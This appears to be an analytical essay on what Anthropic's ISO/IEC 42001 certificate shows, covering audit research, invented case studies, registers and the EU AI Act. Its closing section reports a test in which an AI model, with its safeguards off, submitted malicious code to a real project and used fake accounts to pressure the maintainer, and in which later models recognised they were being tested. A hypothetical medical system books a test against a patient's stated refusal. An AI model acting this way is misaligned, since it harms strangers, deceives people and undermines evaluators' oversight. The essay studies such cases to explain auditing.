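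Researchers have said very little about the certificate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) discuss it in two sentences of *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They write that 42001 auditors check whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand their work. They also write that Anthropic and OpenAI hold accredited certificates covering "model development as well as products". If so, Anthropic's scope is broader than its help page suggests. They cite a 2025 Anthropic document for this, but the January announcement gives no scope, so the broader scope is not yet confirmed.

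Their complaint about understanding has some merit at Anthropic. The company reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. An auditor who sampled one of these tasks could find out who approved the result and when, but not whether that person could explain the code. The standard requires competent staff, but a well-trained engineer can still approve a change without reading it.

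Bodkin and colleagues propose a different audit to deal with this. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI help. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they had fixed the problem.

### A process or a system

The most common criticism of the standard is that certification covers a company's process but doesn't show whether any of its systems are safe. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) describe an invented certified company, TechMed, whose diagnostic software can order a follow-up test without anyone's approval. The software books a test despite a note in the patient's records that the patient declines further testing.

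TechMed's certificate would satisfy a German distributor that wanted proof of mature governance, but it would not help a court decide whether the software should have booked the test. The standard lists a system's degree of autonomy among the factors to consider in a risk assessment, so TechMed should at least have recorded that its software acts by itself. But the standard would not require TechMed to build a control that blocks the booking.

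*CEDAR-42001*, a paper by researchers at Ben Gurion University in Israel, quantifies the gap. The researchers broke clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions, then wrote a full set of management records for an invented robot manufacturer, Meridian Robotics. Meridian had good emergency stops, but it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service, and it listed some controls as implemented without evidence that anyone operated them.

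Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%. The researchers then scored each practice from 0 to 4 on how well the company monitored it, improved it and connected it to the technical parts of the robots. They counted an average of 2.5 or more as high assurance. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers, or 34%, reached that level. Under four other ways of scoring, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

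The researchers wrote Meridian's records and chose the scoring rules themselves, so these percentages don't describe real companies. Meridian would not have received a certificate, because seven of its answers were major nonconformities, which a company has to fix before it can be certified. The exercise does show how a company can meet a requirement weakly, for example by keeping a procedure that nobody monitors.

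The researchers also applied their questions to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by the American company Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath it. Using public reports, they could answer 51 of the 159 questions, and they recorded a nonconformity for 50 of those 51.

Some of these findings were about the vehicle, which lost track of the pedestrian and made an unsafe manoeuvre. Others were about remote staff who could not intervene in time, and about Cruise management's problems with disclosure, escalation, review and corrective action.

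The score of 50 out of 51 may look worse than it is, because accident reports concentrate on failures and rarely describe the routines that worked. Cruise was not a certified company, and the researchers present the case as an application of their method, not a validation of it. The case gives some support to both sides. The standard's requirements cover faults that contribute to accidents, so the distinction between a process and a system is less sharp than critics suggest. But the researchers already knew what had happened, while an auditor visiting Cruise a month earlier would have had to think of asking what the car does when a person is underneath it.

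Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a good argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* for auditing companies and not only their systems. They point out that a developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. Evaluators who test only the best-behaved model can misjudge the company, even if they assess that model correctly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at who makes decisions, how staff produce documents and what incentives those staff face.

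Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine the study of management with technical tests, which supports the idea behind 42001 more than the audit in its present form. They recommend the second of their four levels of assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An audit at that level lasts for months, and the auditors rerun some of the company's own evaluations, attack its systems and interview staff in several departments. A 42001 audit is far shorter and need not include any tests of a model.

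Management standards can also supply things that AI companies' own safety policies lack. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' policies, including Anthropic's, with international standards on risk management. The standards make top management accountable and require continual improvement and enough resources for the work. Most of the companies' policies were vague about resources or didn't mention them. The comparison mainly used ISO 31000, a general standard on risk, and left out 42001, but 42001 contains similar requirements. Ziosi and colleagues also found the standards abstract, slow to change and not designed for frontier AI.

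Whether certification makes AI companies behave better is still largely untested. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, calls the evidence on adoption "thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. An experiment published in 1996 and cited by Bodkin and colleagues indirectly supports the idea that certification helps. People who felt accountable for a decision checked more and relied less on automation. Naming a responsible manager, as 42001 requires, could plausibly have the same effect.

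Financial auditing has a much longer but mixed record. Brundage and colleagues say it shows that outsiders can review very sensitive information under professional rules. But they report that the American body that inspects audit firms has repeatedly found box-ticking that could miss serious problems, and that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. AI certification bodies are also paid by the companies they assess, and they have far less experience than financial auditors.

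### Certification as a starting point

James Kavanagh, who led AI governance at Microsoft and at Amazon's cloud business, calls a certificate "a genuine achievement" in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line* (2026). He says it shows that a company has assigned roles, written policies and begun to build a governance system. But he thinks it reveals "almost nothing about whether any specific AI system is actually behaving safely". He now sells courses in AI governance, so he has a commercial interest in persuading certified companies that they have more to learn.

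Kavanagh wants companies to produce a safety case, a method he takes from offshore engineering and other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

Larkfield, the invented company whose chatbot doubled children's doses in Spanish, passed its audit but would have found it harder to make a safety case. It would have had to argue that the chatbot was safe for the pharmacists who use it, in the languages they use. Tests in English alone would have left an obvious gap in that argument.

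A safety case still needs a capable and independent reader, such as METR was for Anthropic's Risk Report, because the company writes it.

Kavanagh also draws on the 2017 fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats. According to the International Bar Association's *Grenfell report*, the public inquiry heavily criticised two private bodies that tested and certified building products. It found that they had put commercial interests ahead of independence and rigour, and that their work gave a false sense of security. The law firm Howes Percival's *Grenfell Tower an end to the merry go round of buck passing* reports that the inquiry also faulted UKAS, the British accreditation body, for failing to monitor certification bodies properly.

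The comparison is only partly fair. The Grenfell certificates were for products and misled people about how those products would perform. Anthropic's certificate doesn't cover how Claude performs, so it can't be wrong in that way, though readers can still take false comfort from it, as Convergence India did. The comparison fits the institutions better, because a 42001 certificate also depends on a certification body paid by its client and an accreditation body that oversees that body from a distance. Nobody has published evidence that Schellman or ANAB, which accredited it, has failed in the way the inquiry described.

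Firms that sell certification and related advice take a more favorable view. The certification body BSI says the standard gives boards a view of AI risks and leaves a record of decisions about every AI system. LRQA, another certification body, warns in *How I learned to stop worrying and love ISO 42001* (2025) that even the most advanced technology is "futile if poorly governed". These are sensible points about what a good management system can do, but neither firm's marketing offers evidence that certified companies have fewer accidents.

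The consultancy KPMG (2026) also says that certification "is not the end point", meaning that a company should keep maintaining and improving its management system, which the yearly audits encourage. Kavanagh asks for something more demanding, because a company could improve its management system every year without ever making the case that one of its products is safe.

The management system is most useful after something goes wrong. A certified company should have a named person who must deal with the problem, records of who approved what, and a duty to find and remove the cause. A safety case doesn't provide these by itself, so a company that develops dangerous systems has reason to want both.

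### What outsiders can check

A customer or journalist may struggle to find out what a certificate covers. Fabio Rovai of Tesseract Academy studied this in August 2026, using only public evidence. Rovai began with a table in which NIST matches its own guidance on AI risk to ISO/IEC 42001, and describes it as the only such table in the public domain. A program reduced the table's sixteen pages to 281 pairs of references, of which 202 pointed to the guidance in Annex B, 79 to the main clauses and none to the 38 controls in Annex A. The table also follows the standard's final draft, not the published edition.

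Annex B's numbering matches Annex A's, so a reader can usually work out which control NIST meant. The omission is mainly a problem for people building compliance tools and has little bearing on a customer's view of Anthropic.

Rovai downloaded 9,278 records from the UKAS register and found no mention of 42001, nine months after BSI announced that UKAS had accredited BSI for the standard. IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates, doesn't let users list certificates by the body that issued them. ANAB's directory, the most important register for Anthropic, blocked Rovai's software, so the study has no finding about it.

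Rovai also points out a gap of about nineteen months in the rules. Companies could obtain 42001 certificates from December 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the bodies that issue them, appeared only on 7 July 2025. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the purpose of ISO/IEC 42006 as "competent and impartial certification". Anthropic announced its certificate about thirteen months into the gap. The general rules that applied in the meantime already required auditors to be competent and impartial, but they were not written specifically for AI.

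Rovai does not call the early certificates worthless or accuse anyone of misconduct. Some of the difference should disappear with time. Canada's accreditation body now assesses new applications from certification bodies under ISO/IEC 42006. If ANAB applies that standard to existing certification bodies, Anthropic's next full audit, due by about January 2028, should benefit from the newer rules.

Rovai advises buyers to ask a certified supplier for three things:

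- the certificate number
- the names of the certification body and its accreditation body, with the date of accreditation for 42001
- the Statement of Applicability, or at least a list of the Annex A controls the supplier left out

The public can check whether Anthropic's certifier, Schellman, was accredited, because Schellman announced its accreditation before Anthropic announced the certificate. Business customers can probably learn more, because Anthropic invites readers of its help page to request copies of its compliance documents. Anthropic does not appear to have published its Statement of Applicability.

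Rovai's criticism therefore applies more to the general public than to paying customers, who can require an answer as a condition of the contract. Rovai sells a two-week audit of suppliers' claims about AI governance and gains if buyers distrust certificates. But Rovai has published the code and the extracted data, so anyone who doubts the counts can repeat them.

### The EU AI Act

Within days of the announcement, a commenter on Hacker News complained, correctly, that the certificate did not ensure compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The Act places duties on companies for particular AI systems and models, while 42001, as Dhiman puts it, governs an organisation's processes and not "a specific system's market placement". *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* also warns that certification doesn't automatically mean compliance.

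Under the Act, if a high-risk system meets a harmonised European standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard has this legal effect only once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, does not have it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the harmonised standards. Darapaneni and colleagues say that delays in this work led the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk systems in 2026.

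A certified company still has a head start, because some of the new standards adapt texts from ISO and IEC. In the TechMed example, the certificate would reduce the company's work on the quality-management system the Act requires. It would not determine the software's risk class or replace an outside body's assessment.

The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models such as Claude. The EU's code of practice is a much closer guide to those duties than 42001. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. A 42001 auditor would want to see that Anthropic had identified the Act as a law that affects it and had made someone responsible for complying, but the EU's regulators would decide whether Claude complies.

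Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a company accused of negligence could offer the certificate as evidence that it took due care. The records behind the certificate could also help the claimant, for example if they show that a manager signed a form accepting the risk that later caused the harm.

### An illustration: the July 2026 test

One incident illustrates how these arguments apply to Anthropic, though it is not evidence about the quality of Schellman's audits. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called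 the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month.

If the certificate's scope includes this model, an auditor at the next surveillance visit should ask when Anthropic learned of the incident and who took charge of the response. The auditor should also ask whether the company's risk assessment had considered that the model might attack a stranger's project during a test, and whether staff revised the assessment afterwards. Other questions should cover what Anthropic had agreed with the institute about testing with safeguards off, what it found had caused the incident, and whether senior managers reviewed the correction. The Cruise study found faults in the same areas.

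A company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and still have a model that behaves badly, so the incident does not show that the certificate was undeserved. The standard is written on the assumption that things will go wrong, and it requires the company to respond when they do. The certificate also could not have ruled the incident out, because checking a sample of signed forms would not reveal a model's tendency to deceive people.

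An auditor would find it harder to judge whether the correction worked than to find the paperwork for it. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. The auditor could accept the lower attack rate as proof that the correction worked, unless she or her technical expert knew to ask whether the models had recognised the test.
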